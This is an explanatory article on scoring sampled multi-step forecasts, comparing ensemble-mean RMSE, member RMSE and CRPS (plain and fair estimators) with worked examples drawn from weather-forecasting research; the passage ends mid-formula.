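# Scoring sampled multi-step forecasts with CRPS and RMSE

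## What is being scored when a forecast is a set of possible paths?

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are two standard measures of forecast accuracy. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap between a forecast value and the value that occurred. CRPS measures the gap between a whole forecast distribution and the value that occurred. Lower is better for both. Meteorologists, economists and developers of machine-learning models often apply them to forecasts that consist of many simulated futures. The two measures can rank sets of simulations differently.

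The best-known example is weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model 51 times for each forecast. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, one run is an unaltered control, the other 50 have slightly altered starting conditions and model physics, and the longest runs reach 15 days ahead. Each run is a *sample path*, one simulated future with a value for every step of the forecast horizon. The set of paths is an *ensemble*, and each path is a *member*. ECMWF also has a machine-learned ensemble, whose members come from random noise inside a neural network. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, each new random seed produces a new member, so users can have as many as they like.

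A temperature forecast for one place, with M members and H steps, is a table with M rows and H columns. The temperatures later observed form a single further row, the *realised path*. The forecast and its realised path together make one *forecast case*, and scoring the case means grading the whole table against that one row.

### Columns and rows

One column of such a table might hold five members' forecasts of tomorrow's noon temperature: 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 degrees. The *cumulative distribution* gives, for each temperature, the share of members at or below it. Its graph is a staircase that stays at 0 below 1 degree, then steps up to 0.2 at 1 degree, 0.6 at 2 degrees, 0.8 at 3 degrees and 1 at 7 degrees. The *median* is where the staircase passes one half, at 2 degrees. The *mode*, the most probable value, is where it rises most, also at 2 degrees. The *mean* is 3 degrees, because the one warm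 member raises the average. For a smooth distribution, the graph is a curve, and a mode is a value around which the curve is steeper than it is on either side.

The distribution of values in a single column, ignoring the other columns, is the *marginal distribution* for that step. The *joint distribution* is the distribution over whole rows, including how the steps depend on one another. Shuffling the entries within each column independently leaves every marginal distribution unchanged but breaks up the paths.

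The difference between a joint distribution and its marginals matters when a question spans several steps. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, give the example of a risk manager who wants the probability that a portfolio loses more than 5% over five days. The five daily distributions do not determine this probability, because bad days may cluster or cancel out. The paper proves that infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals but give different answers to such questions. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, construct a ten-step example in which the forecast and the real process both follow a standard normal distribution at every step, but the correlation between steps fades at different rates. Checking the forecast at any single step would not reveal this mismatch.

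*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the leading time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to forecast series of any kind, output marginal quantiles instead of a table of paths. A marginal quantile is the value below which a stated share of one step's distribution lies. Anyone with a table of paths can compute these quantiles column by column, but constructing paths from the quantiles requires an extra assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

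### A quantity that settles at +1 or −1

Suppose a quantity is 0 today and will settle at either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A ten-path ensemble that matches these odds has five paths that settle at +1 and five at −1. Once the paths have settled, each marginal distribution has two modes, which makes this a *multimodal* forecast. Its cumulative distribution is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and +1, and 1 from +1 onward. Every number from −1 to +1 is a median because the cumulative distribution stays at one half between those two values. The mean is 0, a value the settled quantity never takes.

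We call this the *two-peak ensemble*. An *all-zero ensemble*, ten copies of a flat path at 0, has the same average path. After the paths settle, though, the two ensembles share no values, and the all-zero ensemble gives no probability to either possible outcome.

Real forecasts do split this way. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, mentions temperature forecasts near a strong, nearly stationary front, where a place ends up on either the warm side or the cold side. Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, searched ECMWF's 50-member, 46-day forecasts for double peaks. A forecast counted only if each peak held at least five members and the density at one of the peaks was at least 1.18 times that of the trough between them. This test wrongly flagged about 5% of single-peaked artificial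 ensembles. In some regions more than 30% of forecasts passed. Over parts of the continents the peaks were as much as 15 °C apart, and the trough was near the ensemble mean. In one Southern Ocean forecast the warmer peak was close to the freezing point of water, which suggests open sea in one group of members and ice in the other. These are peaks in the forecasts, since the weather itself has only one value per day.

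Averaging the members erases such structure. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* warns that when every member contains an intense storm in a different position, the average map shows a weak, spread-out depression. The average of many jagged paths is also smoother than any of them. Forecasters still have a good reason to use the ensemble mean, because beyond the first few days it is more accurate than the control run, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*. A forecast in the middle is never as far off as a forecast of the wrong extreme. Whether this smaller error makes the mean a better forecast depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

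### Scoring functions and scoring rules

A *scoring function* S(x, y) grades a *point forecast*, a single number x, against the outcome y. The usual choices are squared error, (x − y)², and absolute error, |x − y|, which can rank forecasters differently. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean each day, while another said 0.05 every day. The first had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the second had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This could happen because the mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the price distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. Gneiting concludes that a request for "a forecast" is not meaningful unless it specifies which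 feature of the distribution is wanted or which error will be used.

A *scoring rule* S(P, y) grades a whole forecast distribution P against the outcome y. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe scoring rules as error measures for distributions, which is a good way to think of them. Now suppose that outcomes really follow a distribution Q. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports P, that is, the average of S(P, y) when y is drawn from Q. The rule is *proper* if

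S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no report has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first clear statement of the idea to John McCarthy in 1956. Some of the literature turns the sign round and treats scores as rewards. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, do so, and their inequality points the other way.

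An example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows what goes wrong without propriety. A forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.6 and announces some probability x. Let the penalty be the plain distance between x and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is

0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x,

which falls as x rises. Honesty costs 0.48 and a false claim of certainty costs 0.40, so the forecaster does best to announce 1. Square the distances and the expected penalty becomes 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x². Its minimum is at exactly x = 0.6, where it equals 0.24, and the claim of certainty still costs 0.40.

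Meteorologists call it *hedging* when a forecaster reports something other than what they believe, but *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) notes that some meteorologists use the word for changing forecasts after the outcomes are known.

Some natural-looking scores are improper. One is the probability density that the forecast placed on the outcome, with higher density scoring better. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose true belief is a standard normal distribution can improve their expected score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around 0 instead. The logarithm of that density, called the *log score*, is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery also show that the expected squared distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome is improper. Under that score, a forecaster who believes in the two-peak ensemble does best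 by submitting the all-zero ensemble.

A score can also be proper without being strictly proper. One example is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean. The true distribution gets the best expected score, but so does any other distribution with the same mean, which means the two-peak and all-zero ensembles tie. Even a strictly proper score guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first. All forecasters are imperfect in practice, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules may rank them differently however much data there is.

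### Why scores are averages

The inequality is about expected scores, but a single outcome is only one draw. If the quantity in the running example settles at +1, that is compatible with a forecast of even chances and with a forecast of 90% for +1, and it fits a forecast of certain +1 best. This one outcome can't show whether the probability a forecast gave to −1 was right. Ebert (2007) writes in *Verification of Probability Forecasts* that a single rain forecast is neither completely right nor completely wrong unless it was exactly 0% or 100%.

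Many cases together can show things that a single case cannot. Ebert's example uses 346 day-ahead rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, in 2003. The table groups some of them by their stated chance of rain.

| Stated chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days on which it rained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 8 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 16 | 0.47 |
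| 0.9 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |

In every row it rained less often than the forecasts stated. No single dry day could have exposed that.

A forecast needs more than matching frequencies to be useful. It rained on 81 of the 346 days, so a constant forecast of 23%, chosen afterwards from that total, would match the frequencies without distinguishing one day from another. The average squared penalty from the example above, known as the *Brier score*, reflects both how well forecasts match the frequencies and how well they distinguish between days. Despite their exaggeration, the Tampere forecasts scored 0.1445, which is lower and therefore better than the constant forecast's 0.1793.

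The same procedure works for ensembles. Each forecaster's score is the average of S(P, y) over all forecast cases, using each case's own forecast and outcome, and the forecaster with the lower average ranks higher. In any one case, luck may favour the worse forecast. If the event with probability 0.6 happens, the forecaster who claimed certainty gets a squared penalty of 0, while the one who gave the probability as 0.6 gets 0.16. Over ten cases in which the event happens six times, their total penalties are 4 and 2.4 respectively. The comparison also has to use the same cases for every forecaster, as Gneiting and Raftery stress, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

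CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule for any distribution with a finite mean, and it applies to one column of the table at a time. RMSE is based on squared error, a scoring function that takes a single number as the forecast, so using it on an ensemble requires choosing whether to average the members before scoring or score each member separately.

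## What does RMSE see in a set of samples?

The five noon temperatures from the earlier example, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 degrees, have a mean of 3. Suppose the thermometer then shows 4. Averaging the members before scoring gives an error of 1 degree, which is the *ensemble-mean RMSE*. Scoring them separately gives errors of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 degrees. The squares of these errors average 5.4, and the square root of that, 2.32 degrees, is the *member RMSE*. Researchers publish both numbers under the name RMSE.

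Before taking roots, the two differ by 5.4 − 1 = 4.4, which is the variance of the five members, their average squared distance from their own mean. The same holds for any ensemble and any outcome:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the members.

*Forecast verification* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2021) states this identity and warns against confusing the two quantities. It uses "RMSE" for the member version. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global weather models, scores the ensemble mean instead, as does *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026). *ChaosBench* (Nathaniel, Qu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for forecasts up to 44 days ahead, computes an RMSE for each member and averages them, which gives a value close to the member RMSE but never higher. *Probabilistic Emulation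 of a Global Climate Model with Spherical DYffusion* (2024) defines both a member-wise and an ensemble-mean version.

An ensemble is *reliable* if its members and the outcome behave like independent draws from the same distribution. For a large reliable ensemble, the member RMSE is √2 times the ensemble-mean RMSE, or about 41% higher. Anyone who compares RMSEs from two papers without checking which kind each reports could mistake this gap for a difference in skill.

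The result also depends on when the root is taken. The usual procedure is to average the squared errors over all cases and then take one root. At a single location, taking the root for each case first and then averaging gives the mean absolute error instead, because the root of one squared error is the absolute error. The difference is small when each case's squared errors are averaged over a whole map before the root is taken. Rasp and colleagues tried both orders on global forecasts and found differences of less than 2% on average.

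### The best single number

Squared error is a popular choice. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that reported average forecast errors, and 58 of them used it. To see why it rewards the mean, let Y be the outcome, μ its mean and V its variance. The error of a forecast x splits into two parts, x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y). Squaring this and averaging over outcomes gives

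E(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + V.

The cross term disappears because μ − Y is zero on average. V does not depend on x, and the other term is zero only when x = μ, so the mean is the best forecast.

Raising the forecast x by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome below x and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above x. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x. The same reasoning applies to lowering x, so the best forecast under absolute error is the median, which has half of the probability on each side.

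If the five temperatures were equally likely outcomes, forecasting the median, 2 degrees, would give an expected absolute error of 1.4 degrees, and forecasting the mean, 3 degrees, would give 1.6. The mean would have the lower expected squared error, at 4.4 compared with 5.4 for the median. Changing the warmest value from 7 to 70 would raise the mean to 15.6 and leave the median at 2.

For the quantity that settles at +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected squared error of a forecast x is x² + 1. This is lowest at 0, an outcome that cannot occur, and twice as high at +1 or −1. The expected absolute error is 1 for every x from −1 to +1, so forecasting a possible outcome scores no better than forecasting an impossible one between them.

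Replacing squared error with another function that rewards the mean would not help. Gneiting reports a result by Leonard Savage from 1971. Under mild conditions, a scoring function rewards the mean only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function with slope φ′. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only member of the family that depends on nothing but the difference between x and y. Every strict version of these functions picks 0 in the +1/−1 example, because 0 is the mean.

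### Scoring the average of the members

Ensemble-mean RMSE applies squared error to the mean of the forecast distribution P. By the formula above, the expected squared error is V plus the square of the *bias*, the distance between the forecast's mean and the true mean. Squared error applied to the mean is the earlier example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation II*, notes that scoring a distribution by the absolute error of its median is also proper.

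In the +1/−1 example, the two-peak ensemble, the all-zero ensemble and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, N(0,1), all have an ensemble-mean RMSE of 1. The normal distribution has its single peak at 0, where no outcome ever falls. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), which describes a weather model that combines physical equations with machine learning, warns that an ensemble of identical blurry forecasts could have a good RMSE while missing extreme events.

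Forecasters often also check the *spread*, the square root of the average variance of the members. In a large reliable ensemble, the spread equals the ensemble-mean RMSE. The all-zero ensemble fails this test because its spread is 0. But the two-peak ensemble and N(0,1) both pass, since each has a spread of 1 and an RMSE of 1. Rasp and colleagues call the ratio of spread to error only a first-order test.

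All of this assumes that the forecast's mean is known exactly. The average of M random draws has a sampling error of its own, with variance V/M if the ensemble is reliable. The outcome also varies around μ, with variance V. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

V(1 + 1/M).

*Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) gives the derivation. With one member, the squared error doubles and the ensemble-mean RMSE equals the member RMSE. With ten members the RMSE is 4.9% too high, and with 50 it is 1.0% too high. A forecaster who submits ten members therefore scores almost 4% worse than one who submits 50 from the same distribution.

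This also breaks the tie in the +1/−1 example. The two-peak ensemble has five paths on each side, but ten paths drawn at random would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. The squared error of their mean would average 1.1, compared with 1 for the all-zero ensemble, which has no sampling error.

There are two ways to correct for this. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) multiplies the squared error by M/(M + 1), which is right for a reliable ensemble but assumes that the members vary as much as the outcome does. *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026), which forecasts a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms, subtracts the members' estimated variance divided by M. This requires only that the members are independent draws from the forecast distribution, even if that distribution is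 a poor forecast. It would restore the tie above, since it subtracts 0.1 on average from the squared error of the random draws and nothing from that of the all-zero ensemble. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) uses the subtraction for a small ensemble that its developers could not easily enlarge. Corrected scores are also called "fair", as in *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026).

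### Scoring the members separately

For member RMSE, the identity at the start of this section adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. Averaging over outcomes gives

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the forecast.

The last term makes this score improper. A forecaster who honestly reports a distribution with variance V gets 2V, while one who submits copies of the mean gets V. Reducing the spread without changing the mean improves the score, however narrow the forecast already is.

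The table gives both scores for the +1/−1 example. The values for N(0,1) assume a very large number of members.

| Forecast | Ensemble-mean RMSE | Member RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Half the paths at +1, half at −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| N(0,1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Every path at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every path at +1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Whichever way the quantity settles, half of the two-peak ensemble's members are exactly right and the other half are wrong by 2, so their squared errors average 2 and the member RMSE is √2, or 1.41. The all-zero members are always wrong by 1, so their RMSE is 1. Member RMSE therefore scores a value that cannot happen as better than the true distribution. Averaged over the two outcomes, it also gives the true distribution the same score as a forecast in which every member is +1. Even a biased forecast can score better than the true distribution, since the member RMSE is √(1 + 0.81), or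 1.35, if every path settles at 0.9.

Member RMSE scores each member as if it were the only forecast and then averages the results. Whatever error measure is used, some single path has the lowest expected error, and M copies of that path will do at least as well as any varied ensemble. The problem therefore doesn't depend on squaring, and it affects the averaged RMSEs in *ChaosBench* and the average absolute error of the members equally.

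Statisticians have met the same problem when choosing between models. *Properization* (2018) examines a criterion that adds the variance of a model's predictive distribution to the squared error of its mean. This sum is the member score. The best report under it has the right mean and zero variance. The paper's general method for making an improper rule proper replaces each forecast with the report that would score best if the forecast were true, and scores that report instead. For this criterion, the result is the squared error of the mean, which is proper but does not depend on the spread.

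Member RMSE measures how wrong a user would be after picking one path at random and relying on it. It is also useful alongside the ensemble-mean RMSE, because a narrow gap between the two indicates a small spread. Millard, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *DEF*, plot the RMSE of every member, the average of those values and the RMSE of the ensemble mean on the same graph. However, ranking forecasters by member RMSE alone rewards them for understating their uncertainty.

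### Why mean forecasts vary less than reality

So far the forecaster has had no information about which way the quantity will settle. Now suppose that one of two equally common signals, high or low, arrives before each forecast. The quantity settles at +1 in 80% of cases after a high signal and in 20% after a low one. The forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are the means, +0.6 after a high signal and −0.6 after a low one.

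The outcomes in this series have a variance of 1, but the forecasts have a variance of only 0.36. The missing 0.64 is the variance that remains once the signal is known. This is an instance of the *law of total variance*. If X stands for the information available when the forecast is made,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the mean forecasts plus the average variance of the leftover error. The two parts add up because the leftover error averages zero for every value of the signal X, so it is uncorrelated with the forecast. Unless X determines the outcome completely, correct mean forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes.

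A more informative signal would increase the variance of the mean forecasts, but more data would not. If the signal were right 95% of the time, the mean forecasts would be ±0.9 and their variance would rise to 0.81. A million past cases would let a forecaster estimate the 80% and 20% more precisely, but that would only bring the forecasts closer to +0.6 and −0.6.

A forecaster could restore the variability by always forecasting the more likely value, +1 or −1. These forecasts would have a variance of 1, like the outcomes. But one forecast in five would be wrong by 2, giving an RMSE of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the mean forecasts.

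The members of an ensemble can keep the variability of the outcomes. If the ensemble is drawn from the true distribution given the signal, 80% of its paths are at +1 after a high signal, and over all cases its members have the same variance as the outcomes. Roberts and Leutbecher make this equality one of their conditions for a reliable ensemble.

The same arithmetic helps explain how ensemble means perform in practice. A single realistic simulation from a perfect model has an expected squared error of 2V, while a large ensemble's mean gets close to V, and V grows with lead time. In tests on forecasts from 2020, Rasp and colleagues found that the best machine-learned models that gave a single forecast had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's ensemble mean for the first three to six days. After that the ensemble mean had the lowest error, although they don't regard it as a realistic forecast.

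### A path made of averages

The squared error of a path is the sum of the squared errors at its steps. Taking the mean at each step separately therefore gives the path with the lowest expected squared error, which may not resemble any path that could happen.

Suppose a storm will bring 10 mm of rain on one of the next five days, each equally likely, and the other four days will be dry. The mean for each day is 2 mm. A forecast of 2 mm every day has the lowest expected squared error of any single path, even though five days of light rain can't happen here.

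| Forecast for the five days | RMSE |
|---|---|
| 2 mm every day | 4.00 |
| No rain at all | 4.47 |
| 10 mm on one guessed day, otherwise dry | 5.66 |

The guessed storm has the right size and duration, yet it scores worse than a forecast with no storm. A wrong guess adds error twice, once for predicting rain that did not fall and again for missing rain that did. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*.

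An ensemble of five paths, each with the storm on a different day, describes the situation exactly. Its ensemble-mean RMSE is 4.00, the same as for five copies of the light-rain path, and its member RMSE is 5.66, which is worse than the copies' 4.00. Yet only the storm ensemble shows that each day has a 20% chance of heavy rain.

Real rainfall poses the same difficulty because it is patchy and most of its values are small. Rasp and colleagues write that traditional scores heavily favour unrealistically smooth forecasts for such data. For single forecasts of precipitation, their benchmark replaces RMSE with a score that classifies each day as dry, light rain or heavy rain and discourages smoothing.

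## How does CRPS score a whole distribution, and how is it computed from samples?

Suppose the outcome is 7. One forecaster submitted the members 2, 3, 7 and 8, and another submitted 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both ensembles have a mean of 5, so both have an ensemble-mean RMSE of 2. The second ensemble scores better on member RMSE, at 2.12 against 3.24, only because its members lie closer together. The first scores better on CRPS, at 1.125 against 1.625.

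The usual reference for CRPS is *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* by Matheson and Winkler (1976). They had already derived it in a research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), and noted there in a footnote that a colleague named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. Gneiting called the score's origins unclear in slides from 2004. Meteorologists began using it widely only around that time. Gneiting and Raftery placed it within the general theory of proper scoring rules in a report that became a journal article in 2007. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

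### A Brier score at every threshold

Matheson and Winkler wanted to reward people for stating their true beliefs about an uncertain number. The scoring rules available at the time depended on the probability density at the value that occurred, but not on how much probability lay nearby. For example, if the outcome was 7, a forecaster certain of 6 would get the same bad log score as one certain of 2.

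Their solution starts with a yes-or-no question. Pick a threshold z and ask for the probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The Brier score's squared penalty makes an honest answer the best one. If the forecaster doesn't know which threshold the examiner will pick, the best strategy is to be honest about all of them, which means reporting the whole cumulative distribution F. The result would still depend heavily on the threshold picked, so Matheson and Winkler integrated the penalty over every threshold:

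CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a single step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, which is the cumulative distribution of a forecaster who was certain of the right answer. (Matheson and Winkler also allowed some thresholds to count for more than others.)

For the members 2, 3, 7 and 8 and the outcome 7, the integral has three pieces.

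| Thresholds | F | Outcome's step | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The first ensemble's contributions add up to 1.125. For the members 4, 5, 5 and 6, the contributions are 0.0625 between 4 and 5, 0.5625 between 5 and 6, and 1 between 6 and 7, for a total of 1.625. The integral shows how much each part of the scale adds to the score. Most of the second ensemble's score comes from between 6 and 7, because it gives no probability to values above 6.

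CRPS is the average Brier score over a range of thresholds multiplied by the width of that range, although it is often described as the average alone. Over the thresholds from 0 to 10, the first ensemble's average Brier score is 0.1125, so its CRPS is 1.125. Doubling the range by adding thresholds far from the forecast and the outcome would halve the average but leave the product unchanged. Multiplying by the width also gives CRPS the units of the forecast quantity, such as degrees or millimetres.

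The Brier form connects the score to decisions, since many users care about a threshold such as freezing point or the height of a flood wall. CRPS summarises performance over all thresholds but gives no information about any particular one, which ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) describes as both its strength and its weakness.

CRPS is the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions. The same guide describes it as the area between them, which is a helpful picture but omits the squaring. Without squaring, the area for the first ensemble is 0.25 + 2 + 0.25 = 2.5, which is the average absolute error of its members. Like member RMSE, that measure rewards too little spread.

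### Distance to the outcome, minus half the distance between members

For any forecast with a finite mean, CRPS has an equivalent form that needs no integral over thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and it gives the forecaster credit for spread.

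To see why the forms agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the width of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold z below the outcome separates a random draw from the outcome with probability F(z). It separates two random draws from each other with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), half of which is F(z)(1 − F(z)). Subtracting gives

F(z) − F(z)(1 − F(z)) = F(z)²,

which is the squared gap at that threshold. The same argument gives (1 − F(z))² for thresholds above the outcome. Integrating over all thresholds turns these probabilities into average distances.

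In the example, the members 2, 3, 7 and 8 lie 5, 4, 0 and 1 away from the outcome, an average of 2.5. The six pairs of different members are 1, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 1 apart, which adds up to 22. Each pair can be drawn in two orders, so the total is 44. There are 16 ordered ways to draw two members, including drawing the same one twice, which adds nothing. Half the average distance is therefore 44 / 32 = 1.375, and

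CRPS = 2.5 − 1.375 = 1.125.

The members 4, 5, 5 and 6 are closer to the outcome, at an average distance of 2. But their pairwise distances add up to only 12 over both orders, so the credit is 0.375 and the score is 1.625. The first ensemble would have scored 1.125 for any outcome between its members 3 and 7, inclusive.

Subtracting the spread doesn't encourage very wide forecasts, because members that move apart also move away from the outcome. With two members at equal distances d above and below the outcome, the first term is d and the subtracted term is d/2, so the score is d/2 and gets worse as the forecast widens. The distance between two members is never more than the sum of their distances to the outcome, so the subtracted term never exceeds the first.

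If the forecast is a single value x, or many copies of it, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error |x − y|. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this allows a direct comparison between point forecasts and probabilistic ones. A point forecast of 5 would score 2 in the example, worse than either ensemble.

Some distributions also have exact formulas. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

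CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An outcome exactly at the mean gives 0.23σ. Even the luckiest outcome therefore costs something, because the forecast gave probability to other values too.

### What an honest forecast can expect

Suppose that outcomes really follow a distribution with cumulative distribution G, while the forecaster reports F. At a threshold z, the outcome is at or below z with probability G, and the expected Brier score is

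G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

Integrating over all thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz.

The expected CRPS has the same structure as the expected squared error of a point forecast, (x − μ)² + V. Its second term, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is the score an honest forecaster can expect and equals half the average distance between two independent outcomes. The first term is the expected excess over that score. It is zero only if F and G are the same, so CRPS is strictly proper. This requires the second term to be finite, which is why the distributions must have finite means. Matheson and Winkler describe the first term as rewarding honesty and the second as rewarding expertise, since a forecaster who knows more has less uncertainty left.

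If 2, 3, 7 and 8 were the four equally likely outcomes, a forecast with those four values as its members would have an expected CRPS of 1.375. A forecast with members 4, 5, 5 and 6 would have an expected CRPS of 2.125, and one with four copies of the mean, 5, would have 2.5. All three forecasts have a mean of 5, so the expected squared error of the mean is the same for each.

If outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a forecast that matches their distribution has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.564σ. Forecasting only the mean gives an expected CRPS equal to the expected absolute error, 0.798σ, which is 41% higher.

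### Plain and fair CRPS

The calculations above treated the submitted members as the complete forecast. In practice the members are often random draws from a distribution that has no known formula, as with a weather model or a neural network. Replacing the expectations with averages over M members x₁, …, x_M gives the *plain* estimator:

plain CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

This is exactly the CRPS of the staircase-shaped distribution that the members form. It requires no smoothing, an advantage over the log score, which needs a density. Jordan and colleagues warn that if the density is estimated from samples, the log score can be very sensitive to the amount of smoothing when the outcome falls in the tails.

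But the staircase isn't quite the distribution from which the members came. The double sum has M² terms, and M of them compare a member with itself. These zeros pull the average distance between members down by a factor of 1 − 1/M, so the forecaster gets too little credit for spread. The *fair* estimator divides by the number of ordered pairs of different members instead:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

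If the members are independent draws from F, its expected value equals the CRPS of F for any number of members. The table shows the results of both estimators for the example.

| Members | Average distance to 7 | Plain credit | Plain CRPS | Fair credit | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7, 8 | 2.5 | 1.375 | 1.125 | 1.833 | 0.667 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.625 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The correction lowers the first ensemble's score more because its members are further apart. Comparisons between small ensembles using plain CRPS are therefore biased towards the narrower one.

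On average, the plain estimator is too high by half the mean distance between two draws, divided by M. For a reliable ensemble, half that mean distance is also the expected CRPS, so

expected plain CRPS = (1 + 1/M) × true expected CRPS.

For a reliable ensemble, the average CRPS is 10% higher with ten members than with infinitely many, 2% higher with 50 and 1% higher with 100. A reliable ten-member ensemble therefore scores almost 8% worse than a reliable 50-member ensemble from the same distribution. Squared error increases by the same percentages, but taking the square root roughly halves the effect on RMSE.

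Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, found a similar gap in real forecasts. They scored the Canadian weather service's 21-member ensemble for wind speed at one point in France, 42 hours ahead. For 2011, the plain estimator averaged about 0.75 metres per second and the fair one about 0.70, a difference of 7%. A reliable ensemble of that size would show a difference of about 5%.

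### The limits of the fair version

With two members, fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, so a zero score in one case doesn't mean the forecast was perfect. If the members are a and b, with b the larger, their average distance to an outcome between them is (b − a)/2, and the spread term that fair CRPS subtracts is also (b − a)/2. If the outcome lies outside the pair, the score is its distance to the nearer member.

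The estimator still works on average, because two independent draws often fall on the same side of the outcome. But it requires independent draws. A forecaster who could choose the members could submit −1000 and +1000 for every temperature forecast and always score zero. With a single member, the fair version is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

The fair estimator also leaves individual scores noisy. Zamo and Naveau drew 1,000 ensembles of each size from a standard normal distribution and scored them against one fixed outcome, for which the exact CRPS is 0.2365. Errors of 10% occurred even with several hundred members. For the fair estimator, the middle half of the scores lay within about 7% of the true score with 100 members and within about 4% with 300. Averaging over many cases reduces the noise much more than adding members does. With ten members, the average plain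 score stabilized after about 300 cases but was too high, while the average fair score came close to the true value.

Whether to apply the correction depends on what is being evaluated. *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, explains that treating the members as the whole forecast implies that the outcome has no chance of exceeding the highest member, which is rarely what a forecaster means. But people who use the forecast have only those members to go on, so the package uses plain CRPS by default. Zamo and Naveau similarly recommend plain CRPS for judging an ensemble as issued and fair CRPS for judging how well it would do with unlimited members.

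The double sum is slow for large ensembles, since 1,000 members require a million comparisons. Sorting the members first avoids this. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest member,

plain CRPS = (2/M) Σ (1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − (i − ½)/M)(x₍ᵢ₎ − y).

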